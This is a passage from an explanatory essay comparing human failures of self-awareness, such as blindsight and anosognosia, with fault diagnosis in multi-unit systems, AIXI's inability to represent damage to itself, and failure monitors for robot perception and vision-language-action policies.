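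A 63-year-old man, P4, did not fit this pattern at first. He responded to none of the targets in his blind field, but his eyes reacted to images there. In an interview, he said he sometimes felt movement, clicking or vibration on that side. He had thought these sensations were random and unrelated to the test. The researchers then asked him to press the key for any sensation in that area, whether or not he thought an image had caused it. He responded to 54% of the targets and never when nothing had appeared.

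P4 had experiences that depended on the targets, but he left them out of his answers because he did not know of the connection, not merely because he was cautious about a faint image. Changing the instructions was enough to make him report them, as Phillips would predict.

P4's judgement of the targets' orientation is harder for Phillips to explain. He was right about 34 of the 54 targets he responded to, or 63%, a little better than chance. He described these answers as instinct or "inspired guess". He could have detected a target from a feeling of vibration, but it is hard to see how he could have judged its orientation that way. He may therefore have been aware that a target was present but unaware of the information that guided his guess about its orientation. However, the result would have been indistinguishable from guessing if he had given two or three more wrong answers.

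Another participant, P5, may have been an example of the opposite. Her blinks and small eye movements reacted to images in the blind field much as they did on the good side, but she reported seeing anything there only about a dozen times and never described other sensations. She may have processed the images unconsciously, or had experiences that the questions didn't bring out. Eye measures can't distinguish these possibilities until researchers have shown that the measures reliably track awareness. In this study, a computer program that used them to tell images from blanks did no better than chance in the blind field of either group.

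### A ball player and two monkeys

J.K., a Taiwanese athlete, lost his sight after a car accident in 2009. He could still sometimes hit a ball or catch a Frisbee, although he couldn't see their shapes. Brain scans showed no damage to V1, and a court found him guilty of fraud. In *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis*, Lane, Liou and colleagues (2024) tested whether his brain processed images normally.

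Researchers showed J.K. 360 pictures of six faces, one of them his own. In a man with normal sight, the brain's response to his own face began to differ from its response to the others after 247 milliseconds. J.K. showed no clear difference, apart from a 29-millisecond stretch that the researchers thought was probably noise. A flashing checkerboard activated only his right visual cortex. Holding his breath, which normally increases blood flow throughout the cortex, produced a weak response in much of his visual cortex. This last result would be hard to fake, but each test had only one healthy person for comparison.

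J.K. reported that he sometimes saw a patch of yellow when a ball came towards him. The patch appeared late and kept hovering in front of him after the ball had hit him in the forehead. He had to ignore the patch to hit the ball. This suggests that the visual experience he could describe did not guide his arm.

However, Phillips's claim concerns deliberate choices, such as whether a line is horizontal, and not the fast adjustment of a movement already under way. J.K. also had help from sound, because the thrower usually called out before throwing. After three months of practice he caught the Frisbee only about 10% of the time. His lack of response to his own face shows at most that he didn't recognise it. Both sides would expect this, since someone who saw only vague patches of colour wouldn't recognise it either.

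Monkeys can't describe their experience, so researchers compare two tests. In one, the animal has to decide for itself that something has appeared, and in the other, a cue tells it when to respond. Monkeys tested long after losing V1 often do much better with a cue. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, tested two monkeys only three to four weeks after surgeons removed part of V1 on one side. The monkeys earned a reward for moving their eyes to a white dot. In the cued test, the central spot they were looking at vanished just as the dot appeared, while in the uncued test it stayed on.

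The researchers compared the results at places in the blind field where the monkeys had never moved their eyes correctly without the cue. The figures are medians across these places:

| | Monkey 1, no cue | Monkey 1, cue | Monkey 2, no cue | Monkey 2, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eye movement | 88.6% | 38.3% | 90.9% | 50.9% |
| Eye movement in the wrong direction | 10.0% | 47.7% | 7.7% | 45.5% |
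| Correct eye movement | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The cue made the monkeys much more willing to move their eyes, as a lower criterion would, but it did not significantly increase the number of correct movements. If they had merely been reluctant to act on good information about the dot's position, many of the extra movements should have gone to the right place. At this early stage, the older pathway does not seem to have provided such information at most of these locations. The cued test had no blank trials, so the researchers could not calculate d′ for it. In the uncued test, the monkeys moved their eyes more often after the operation, even when no dot appeared, and tended to look towards the edges of the blind area.

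The study suggests that the useful form of blindsight takes time to develop, although it can't show what the monkeys experienced. Helen's improvement over seven years and G.Y.'s reorganised brain are consistent with gradual development. A patient who shows no hidden ability in an early test may show one months later, even though their report hasn't changed.

### Touch, faces and skills

Similar gaps between ability and report appear outside vision. In 1983 Jacques Paillard and colleagues described a woman who could not feel a touch on her right hand but could point with her left hand to where somebody had touched it. Russell Bauer showed photographs of familiar faces to a man who could no longer recognise them, and read out possible names. The man could not pick the right name, but his skin response tended to be strongest when he heard it. The amnesic patient H.M., studied by Brenda Milner,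 learned over three days to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, though each day he did not remember having done it before. A cautious criterion could explain the woman's answers if she had a faint sensation that she didn't call touch. It explains H.M. less naturally, because he was not trying to detect anything faint. He had kept the skill but could not remember the practice, which could have shown him that he had it.

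### Why the report falls short

People with blindsight can underrate their ability for two reasons. The information may guide a choice without reaching the processes that produce the report, which leaves the person with nothing to describe, however carefully somebody asks. They can learn from their scores that their guesses are good, as G.Y. seems to have done, but they can't tell a good guess from a bad one on any single trial. Alternatively, the information may reach those processes, but the person sets the threshold for reporting it too high or doesn't recognise an odd sensation as a sign of something in front of them. Better instructions should then improve the report at once, as they did for P4.

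Both may happen in one person, and perhaps on one trial, if information about a target's presence reaches the report but information about its orientation does not. An experiment that Megan Peters and Lau designed for healthy people could help to separate them. As Brogaard and Gatzia describe it, people see two intervals, only one of which contains a tilted pattern. They judge the tilt in both and then bet on the judgement they trust more. The bet is a forced choice, so a general reluctance to say "seen" can't affect it. People should tend to bet on the interval with the pattern if the information reaches their self-assessment. If they judge the tilt correctly but bet at random, they are no more confident in a good answer than in a guess about a blank screen. Even an ideal observer with a weak signal would sometimes bet on the blank interval, so only bets worse than the ideal observer's count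 as evidence that information is not reaching self-assessment. Healthy people's bets were no worse than the ideal observer's.

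## When a faulty system can detect its own fault

People fail to notice paralysis, blindness and memory loss for different reasons, but in each case, as with machines, we can ask whether the damage that causes a fault also stops the system from detecting it. A failure monitor, a process that checks whether another process is working and reports the result, can catch nearly every fault and still miss the few that disable the monitor itself.

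### The chance of an undetected fault

A fault goes undetected if it occurs and the monitor misses it:

P(undetected fault) = P(fault) × P(monitor misses it, given the fault)

Suppose a machine develops a fault in 1% of cases and its monitor misses 5% of faults. If the monitor's lapses don't depend on what went wrong in the machine, the chance of an undetected fault is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, or one case in 2,000.

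Now suppose that 20% of faults also disable the monitor. It misses all of these, and 5% of the rest:

P(monitor misses it, given the fault) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The chance of an undetected fault is now 0.24%, nearly five times as high. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both a component and the safeguard meant to detect its failure. For example, a fire that starts in the fuse box can disable a smoke alarm that runs on the house's wiring.

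A better monitor does little to solve the problem:

| Monitoring | Undetected faults, no common cause | Undetected faults, 20% also disable the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor that misses 5% | 0.05% | 0.24% |
| One monitor that misses 1% | 0.01% | 0.208% |
| Two monitors that each miss 5%, independently | 0.0025% | 0.202% |
| One monitor that otherwise misses nothing | 0% | 0.2% |

To get below 0.2%, the designers would have to separate the monitor from whatever damages the machine. They might not realise this from testing. If they introduced only faults that didn't damage the monitor, they would measure a miss rate of 5%, when the true rate is almost 25%.

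The common cause also makes the lack of an alarm less reassuring. If the monitor never gives false alarms, the lack of an alarm lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.05% in the independent case and to 0.24% in the common-cause case. If every fault disabled the monitor, the chance would stay at 1%. Memory loss comes close to this extreme because it also removes the record of failures. A stroke can be a common cause too, if one artery supplies both a function and its monitor.

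Justin Kruger and David Dunning made a similar claim about healthy people in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They argued that people who write ungrammatical sentences lack the knowledge they would need to see their mistakes, because writing and judging grammar take the same skill. In tests of humour, grammar and logic, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that two effects could explain this pattern without any special lack of insight. Scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include people who were unlucky that day, and their estimates will tend to be nearer the middle than their scores (regression to the mean). If most people also think they are a little above average, the lowest scorers will look the most overconfident. Joyce Ehrlinger, Dunning, Kruger and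 colleagues replied in 2008 that low scorers still overrated themselves after a correction for the unreliability of the tests. In one of the original experiments, a short lesson in logic also helped low scorers judge their earlier answers more accurately, which bad luck would not explain. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated two of the experiments in 2021 with several thousand people, and the results best fitted a model in which low scorers are worse at telling whether an answer is right. The effect is probably real, but the gap between the 12th and 62nd percentiles exaggerates it.

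### Units that test each other

A system with several parts can have them check each other. In 1967 Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien worked out what this can achieve in a computer made of many processors. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, restate their model, which has these rules:

- Each unit is either working or faulty.
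- Units test other units, and each test ends in a pass or a fail.
- A working tester always gives the right verdict.
- A faulty tester may give either verdict, so its verdict means nothing.
- Somebody outside the system collects the verdicts and decides which units are faulty, on the assumption that at most t of them are.

The system is t-diagnosable if the outsider can always identify every faulty unit under that assumption.

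When a single unit tests itself, a pass doesn't show that it works, because a faulty unit may pass itself too. A fail does show a fault if a working unit always passes itself. People with blindsight don't fit this pattern, because they report a complete loss of sight where some visual ability remains.

With two units that test each other, and at most one fault, these verdicts are possible:

| Faulty unit | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on A |
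|---|---|---|
| Neither | Pass | Pass |
| A | Pass or fail | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass or fail |

If A passes B and B fails A, the outsider can tell that only A is faulty. But this pattern isn't guaranteed, and if each unit fails the other, the outsider knows that one is faulty but not which. Questionnaires that compare a patient's rating with a caregiver's have the same limitation.

A third unit is enough to settle the matter. Suppose A tests B, B tests C and C tests A:

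| Faulty unit | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Pass or fail | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |

Each single fault can produce two patterns. The six patterns are all different, and none of them is three passes, so the outsider can always identify the faulty unit. The outsider looks for a unit that passed when tested but failed the next unit, which must be the faulty one. For example, if B passes C and C fails A, then A is faulty. If A worked, C's verdict would be wrong, so C would be the one faulty unit, and B, which works, would have failed it.

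The same reasoning gives the general rule that identifying up to t faulty units takes at least 2t + 1 units, each tested by at least t others. With only 2t units, the outsider might see two groups of t, where each group passes its own members and fails every unit in the other. Either group could be faulty. And if fewer than t units test a particular unit, all its testers could be faulty, leaving no reliable test of it.

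Five units are enough to identify two faults, but five units in a ring can identify only one, because each has a single tester. If unit 5 reports that unit 1 is faulty and every other test is a pass, then unit 1 is faulty. That makes its pass for unit 2 unreliable, so unit 2 may be faulty too. If each unit tested the next two in the ring, the system could identify any two faults, but it would need ten tests instead of five.

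Even with enough units and enough testers, some arrangements fail. In the full theorem, with n units in total, every group of n − 2t + p units must also test more than p units outside the group, for each p from 0 to t − 1. Otherwise a large part of the system could be testing mostly its own members.

It is easier to detect that a system has a fault than to identify which part is faulty. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, call these tasks fault detection and fault identification. The ring of three can identify the faulty unit if there is only one, but it can detect a fault when either one or two units are faulty. In both cases, a working unit tests a faulty one and fails it. If all three are faulty, every test may pass.

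The guarantee holds only if at most t units are faulty, and a common cause can make more than t faulty at once. If A and B are both faulty, A may pass B, B may fail C, and C will correctly fail A. An outsider who assumes a single fault would then conclude that C is faulty, though it is the only unit that works. If each unit is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are faulty at once about 0.03% of the time. If a fifth of each unit's faults come from an event that makes all three faulty, this rises to about 0.22%.

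### Sensors that check each other

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone applied the model to the part of a self-driving car that works out where the car is. Their example has eleven modules, which draw on satellite positioning (GPS), cameras, a laser scanner (lidar), motion sensors and a detailed map. The processors in the 1967 model all did the same calculation, so they could compare answers directly. These modules produce different kinds of output, and the tests have to check whether the outputs are plausible and consistent:

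- The module that estimates movement from camera images can fail the camera if an image is far too dark.
- A module that receives data from three motion sensors can fail the one that disagrees with the other two.
- The map module can fail the GPS if it puts the car in a lake.
- The module that combines all the position estimates can fail one that is far from the rest.

By the 2t + 1 rule, eleven modules would be enough to identify five faults. But one module has only two testers, which reduces the limit to two. The condition on groups then reduces it to one, because eight of the modules together test only one module outside their group. The car is therefore guaranteed to identify a faulty module only when no other module is faulty. One bad laser scan might exceed this limit, since it feeds both a module that estimates the car's movement and another that matches the scan to the map.

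Antonante and colleagues also let modules test each other's outputs from different moments. A car can't jump several metres in a hundredth of a second, so two position estimates that imply such a jump can't both be right. In a small example with three modules, the system could identify one fault using outputs from a single moment, and three faults using outputs from three successive moments. However, the researchers count a module separately at each moment, so one module that stays broken throughout counts as three faults.

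Assuming that a working tester is always right is also less safe here than with identical processors. A working map module with an outdated map could reject a correct GPS reading.

### Damage the system cannot consider

Even with good evidence, a system can't conclude that it is damaged unless damage is one of the possibilities it considers. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, makes this precise:

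odds of damage after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if there is damage

If a system starts with one-in-a-million odds that it is damaged, two separate observations that are each a thousand times more likely if it is damaged bring the odds to even. No evidence can raise odds that start at zero. Most patients who deny paralysis don't seem to start at zero, since they know what paralysis is and some of them recognise it in other people.

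AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, may have this problem. It is a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that nobody could build, because it would need unlimited computing power. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, AIXI repeatedly sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

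The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger argued that an agent such as AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own hardware is damaged. Its hypotheses describe what it will observe after each action, but not the calculations that choose the actions. It could learn that anvils crush computers, and even that a particular computer is attached to its camera, but it would still expect to go on thinking and choosing as before after an anvil crushed that computer. It might drop an anvil on the computer to see what happened. Bensinger argued that a sensor reporting the state of AIXI's circuits wouldn't help, because AIXI would treat the readings as more data about the outside world.

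AIXI also can't represent itself. No program can simulate AIXI, so it doesn't consider any environment that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the proofs of AIXI's good performance don't apply to such an environment, because they assume that the true environment is one AIXI considers.

Part of Bensinger's case was that AIXI can't expect its own death. In its standard form it can, according to Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability that no observation will come:

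P(death now) = 1 − sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations

But they also prove that AIXI's estimate of this probability shrinks towards zero the longer it survives, whatever the real danger. Suppose, for illustration, that AIXI is in an environment with a 10% risk of death at every step, but considers it equally likely that it is in a safe environment that is otherwise identical.

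| Steps survived | Belief that the environment is dangerous | Estimated risk at the next step | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

Surviving is always evidence that the environment is safe, and the only decisive evidence against this would be AIXI's death, which would end its learning. AIXI's estimate of the danger falls only for risks it takes. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, it can go on believing that jumping would be fatal.

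Whether AIXI tries to avoid death also depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. Death is worth a reward of 0 because no further rewards arrive. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, but if they run from −1 to 0, it is the best. Death here means that observations stop, so it doesn't cover damage that leaves the agent running but reasoning badly, which is closer to anosognosia.

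Wyeth and Hutter concede that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses actions. They analysed a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. For some sequences of actions, it never reliably learns even a trivial environment in which each reward copies the last action. Adjusting the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this for any environment without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that cause the failure, so the result doesn't show that it would behave badly in practice.

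Wyeth and Hutter think a version called reflective AIXI is more promising. It considers a wider range of environments, including ones that contain agents as powerful as itself, so it can at least consider a world it is part of. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would handle improvements to its own reasoning. Damage to its reasoning raises much the same question. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and modelled the agent as a set of bits inside the environment, which makes damage easy to represent. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

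Other defenders of AIXI say the problem may not matter much in practice. For thousands of years, many people believed their minds were separate from their bodies, yet they still protected their heads. Engineers could also give an AIXI-like robot low rewards whenever it came close to harm, which would serve the same purpose as pain in people. The comparison with people partly supports Bensinger, though. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves severely, even when they know that bodies can be damaged. Pain also teaches an agent to avoid particular dangers without teaching it that its own reasoning could be damaged.

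Another proposal would give the agent a comparator, with which it would check the actions it saw itself carry out against those it calculated it should have chosen. Engineers would harmlessly interfere with its circuits while it was learning. From any differences, the agent could learn that outside events can change what it does, and could infer that a falling anvil would do so permanently. The method can reveal damage to the agent's actions but not to its calculation of what it should have chosen, because it relies on that calculation being correct.

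## Failure monitors for robot perception

Glare, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar room can disrupt the perception of a robot that steers by camera, and its movements may still look normal for some time. Engineers therefore add a failure monitor that can stop the robot or call for help. The monitor may not raise an alarm if the same problem also disabled it, much as a stroke can damage both an ability and the patient's awareness of losing it.

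Much recent work concerns robot arms. An arm's policy, the learned program that turns sensor readings into movements, is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLAs succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they trained on, but in only 30–60% at new ones. New tasks are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it meets in use. Alarms matter most under distribution shift, but the new conditions may be just as unfamiliar to the monitor.

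There are five main designs:

| Design | What it reads | How engineers train it | Output | Fault that would disable it along with perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | The probabilities in the network's output | No extra training | An uncertainty score | An image that makes the network wrong but leaves its probabilities extreme |
| A second model | Raw camera images | On images labelled with how well perception did | A predicted chance of failure | A camera problem that neither model met in training |
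| Agreement between sensors or modules | Outputs that should be consistent | Little or no training | Pass or fail | A condition that misleads all the sources in the same way |
| A probe on internal activations | Numbers inside the policy's network | Usually on successful and failed runs | A failure score | An image that the network encodes as normal |
| A check on task progress | Video or internal activations | Often on successful runs only | How far the robot is behind schedule | An error that leaves the task apparently on schedule |

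Most studies grade monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. Like the forced-choice scores in blindsight, AUROC leaves out the criterion, which for a monitor is the score at which it raises an alarm. A working monitor needs a criterion, so it can raise many false alarms even if its AUROC is high.

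### The network's own confidence

A network that outlines surgical instruments on video gives each pixel a probability p of belonging to an instrument. A common measure of its uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

A pixel with a p of 0.5 has the highest possible entropy, 0.69, and a pixel with a p of 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. Suppose smoke obscures the picture so much that the network gives every pixel a p of 0.01. It misses every instrument, but its entropy is close to zero, so a monitor that checks only entropy raises no alarm. The network has no output that means "no usable picture", so it outputs "no instrument here" instead. People with Anton syndrome have a related problem if the loss of the visual signal goes undetected.

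Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, found such failures in recordings of robotic surgery. They left a trained network unchanged and degraded 825 test frames in six ways (blur, motion blur, noise, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression), at five strengths each. A frame counted as a failure if the network's outline overlapped too little with the true one. Entropy identified the failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.481). Its AUROC was 0.32 under noise and 0.33 under altered brightness, so in those conditions the network was usually more confident about the frames it got wrong.

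The researchers' own monitor combines 22 measurements that don't require access to the network's internals. They cover the network's confidence, the shape of the outline, its change since the previous frame and the quality of the image. After training on five kinds of degradation, the monitor scored 0.814 on the sixth, nearly as high as when it had trained on all six (0.827).

A monitor could do well on this test just by recognising bad images. Pham and colleagues therefore tested whether the monitor could tell correct outlines from failed ones using only degraded frames. It scored 0.946, compared with 0.594 for entropy. The 0.946 overstates this ability because it pools mild and severe degradation, and a monitor can raise its score by detecting severe degradation, which causes more failures. Within a single strength of degradation, the monitor scored between 0.81 and 0.86.

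Choosing an alarm threshold was harder. With a single threshold that missed 10% of failures overall, the monitor missed half of the failures under the mildest degradation and 5% under the most severe. Using a separate threshold for each strength of degradation brought every miss rate to about 10%, but raised the false alarm rate under the mildest degradation from 12.8% to 58.7%. To use separate thresholds, a hospital would also have to estimate the strength of the degradation, which the experimenters knew because they had set it.

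Entropy can be the better monitor for some networks. On SAM2, a general-purpose outlining network, it scored 0.984 and the researchers' monitor scored 0.896. SAM2's probabilities evidently became less extreme when it was wrong, while the surgical network's often didn't. An engineer can't tell from the entropy alone which kind of network they have. The test frames came from only three operations and the degradation was artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to other hospitals.

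The output probabilities of robot policies also predict failure poorly. Gu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate four uncertainty measures for two VLAs. The measures' average AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 on familiar tasks and from 0.54 to 0.62 on new ones.

### A second model that reads the same images

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, trained a separate network to predict when a drone's vision would fail. The drone flew through dense forest, estimated depth from a single forward-facing camera, and used the estimate to choose among 78 possible flight paths. To train the second network, they mounted a pair of stereo cameras beside the single one and treated the stereo depth map as correct. The network learned to predict, for each video frame, the share of flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged clear or blocked.

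The second network learned to predict the drone's reliability from the images alone, and in flight it output a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved for three seconds without turning, to get a different view. The idea is that predicting a failure can be easier than avoiding it, since one system may be unable to measure depth in a blurred image while another can still recognise the blur.

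Sadegh Rabiee and Joydeep Biswas applied the idea to ground robots. In *IVOA* (2019), a second model learns to predict which parts of an image will make the robot miss an obstacle or avoid one that isn't there. It learns from the readings of a depth sensor that is available only some of the time. In *IV-SLAM* (2020), the model predicts which parts of an image will cause errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. The robot gives those parts less weight instead of stopping, much as predictive coding gives less weight to imprecise signals. With the model, the robot travelled over 70% further between tracking failures.

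In all these systems, the second model has its own network but uses the same camera as the first. It can detect a dirty lens if its training included dirty lenses. A condition absent from both models' training, such as a first snowfall, could mislead both. The sensor that supplies the ground truth can also fail. If the stereo cameras also work poorly in the dark, for example, the second model may learn to treat bad estimates as good ones.

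Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, added a forward model to this design. Their monitor has two parts:

- A detector reads the camera images through a vision network separate from the policy and outputs the current risk of failure.
- A predictor takes the same images and the movement the policy proposes, and estimates what the detector's internal representation will be after the movement. The detector then scores this predicted state.

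The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. The predictor works before the robot moves, as the brain's forward model can, but it doesn't compare its prediction with what happens afterwards. The proposed movement does contribute to the result, since substituting a movement from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag) from 0.764 to 0.665.

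The two parts miss many of the same failures. At one threshold setting, the detector missed 30 of 75 failures by OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and the predictor missed 17. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 30 × 17 / 75 ≈ 7 of the same failures, but both missed 13. For another VLA, π0, the expected number was four and the actual number was nine. Both parts use the same images and learned representation, so this looks like a common-cause failure, although some failures may be hard for any monitor to catch. Using both parts also increased false alarms on OpenVLA's 75 successful runs to 21, from 14 for the detector alone and 13 for the predictor alone.

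Since the monitor uses nothing from inside the policy, the researchers could train it on one VLA's runs and use it on the other. On π0, its balanced accuracy was 0.865 after training on π0 and 0.818 after training on OpenVLA. On OpenVLA, the drop was larger, from 0.770 after training on OpenVLA to 0.676 after training on π0.

### Agreement between sensors and between moments

The modules in Antonante and colleagues' self-driving car check each other in this way. This requires no examples of failure, but agreement between sources is reassuring only if they don't fail together. Heavy snow, for example, can obscure a camera's view and scatter a laser scanner's beam.

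A robot arm with few sensors can still compare its policy's plans at successive moments, as a monitor called Sentinel does in Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). If the policy plans eight movements, carries out two and then plans eight more, the last six movements of the old plan and the first six of the new one cover the same moments. Sentinel measures how much these two sets of movements differ and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than in successful runs.

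A policy that stalls or drifts steadily in the wrong direction can pass this test, because a wrong plan can be consistent, just as a patient can give the same confident answer about a paralysed arm every day. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, to judge whether the robot is making progress. Agia reports that the combination detected over 97% of previously unknown failures in simulated and real tasks with diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise.

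The consistency check on its own did much worse with other policies. Gu and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 0.63 on familiar tasks and 0.65 on new ones. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues measured 0.48 with the VLA π0.5 (*Progress Probes P²*, 2026). OpenVLA can't use the check because it plans only one movement at a time, so its plans never overlap.

### Probes on the policy's internal activations

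Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Gu and colleagues recorded the last-layer activations of several vision-language-action models and plotted them for many runs. Failing runs clustered in the same region of the plot, regardless of the task. In one run, the robot dropped a pot partway through, and the model's activations moved into this region as the run began to fail.

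Their monitor is a small network that reads these activations and outputs a failure score at each step. They trained it on successful and failed runs, labeled only by final outcome. They then set the alarm threshold so that no more than a chosen share of successful runs should set off the alarm. This guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and distribution shift can violate that assumption.

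The simpler version of the monitor had an average AUROC of 0.814 on familiar tasks and 0.780 on new ones across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. For OpenVLA, the scores were only 0.727 and 0.735. LogpZO, which detects unusual activations, scored 0.797 on familiar tasks but 0.710 on new ones. Activations during a new task may look unusual even when the task is going well.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes a failure detector that had a high AUROC but was not a useful alarm. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, 20 times each, with and without a black rectangle over part of the camera image. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

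In failed runs where the rectangle covered part of the camera image, the probe scored 0.972, while a comparison measure of how much the robot's movements varied when the image changed slightly scored 0.496. The same probe scored 0.689 when the researchers shifted the image instead. On undisturbed images it gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, which would make it impractical as an alarm. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 undisturbed runs in the main experiment.

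The 0.972 is also less impressive than it looks because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe may partly have recognised runs it had effectively been trained on. Mahato and Ren say that the results don't establish prediction on independent runs. The results also don't show that the policy uses the information the probe found.

### Falling behind schedule

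Bhardwaj and colleagues also read a VLA's activations, but trained their probe to estimate progress instead of failure. They recorded successful runs and labelled each step with the fraction of the run that remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. No human had to label anything, and the researchers needed no failed runs. The monitor compares the probe's estimate with the schedule of an average successful run:

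score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − steps taken / average length of a successful run)

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, a robot should have 0.4 of the task left after 60 steps. If the probe estimates that 0.7 is left, the score is the difference, 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold, which never happens when the robot is ahead of schedule.

In simulation, the monitor's AUROC for whole runs was 0.909, and 0.900 on tasks the probe had not trained on. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the monitor had detected 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. A warning near the end may be too late to prevent damage.

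The researchers then tested a real robot arm on six tasks, with 20 runs of each. The progress probe averaged 0.81 on tasks absent from its training, and Gu and colleagues' monitor, retrained on the same tasks, averaged 0.60. The probe's worst score was 0.26, for pouring coffee beans without spilling, when its training had included that task. It scored 0.84 when its training had left the task out. Such a large reversal suggests that the scores for single tasks are unreliable. The researchers report an average of 0.78 for the test on familiar tasks, but the six scores average 0.72.

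This design is likely to miss spills, since a robot can finish pouring on time and still leave beans on the table. The probe also can't detect a cup slipping from the gripper if the policy's activations don't change. Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, doesn't depend on those activations because it estimates progress from video. It scored 0.779 without extra training and 0.922 after training on successful and failed runs, but it took about 550 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for the probe. It also relies on a camera, so a blocked lens could still mislead both the policy and Robometer.

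### New to the monitor or new to the policy

The gaps between familiar and new conditions vary widely:

| Monitor | Measure | Familiar | New | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | AUROC | 0.814 | 0.780 | Tasks |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, simulation | AUROC, whole runs | 0.909 | 0.900 | Tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy | 0.770 | 0.677 | Tasks |
| Mahato and Ren | AUROC, single steps | 0.972 | 0.689 | Kind of image fault |
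| Pham and colleagues | AUROC, single frames | 0.827 | 0.814 | Kind of image fault |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. Liu and colleagues also set their thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks, which a robot in an unfamiliar home would not have.

In the first two rows, "new" mostly means new to the monitor. In three of their four tests, Gu and colleagues used policies that had already trained on the benchmark, and Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their policy on all the tasks before withholding some from the probe. These results show that a monitor can transfer to tasks covered by the policy's training, but they don't cover the more dangerous case in which the policy and the monitor are both outside their training.

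The tests with image faults come closer to this case. OpenVLA had no special training for shifted images, and the probe was trained only on black rectangles. The surgical monitor did better on an unfamiliar fault, perhaps because it was trained on five other kinds. If so, training on varied faults may prepare a monitor for new ones better than training on more examples of a single fault.

### A damaged body and a working monitor

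Some robots can notice damage to their own bodies. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that began without knowing how its parts fitted together. It worked this out in steps:

1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A search program generated several possible models of the body that would explain the recording.
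3. The program chose the next movement to be one on which these models disagreed most.
4. After 16 rounds, the robot used the best model to plan a way of walking.

When the researchers shortened one leg, the robot's movements no longer matched the model's predictions. The search started again, found a model with a shorter leg, and produced a new way of walking. In *Task-agnostic self-modeling machines* (2019), Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson did something similar with a robot arm. The arm made random movements and learned from them to predict where its hand would end up after each command. After the researchers replaced one part with a deformed copy, the arm detected the change, updated its model and resumed picking up and placing objects with little loss of performance.

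These robots could compare the signal they received with the one they expected and update their stored model. Only the leg or arm was damaged, and the systems that checked it still worked. They are like the many stroke patients who soon realise that an arm is paralysed. Anosognosia would require further damage to the sensors, the comparison or the learning.

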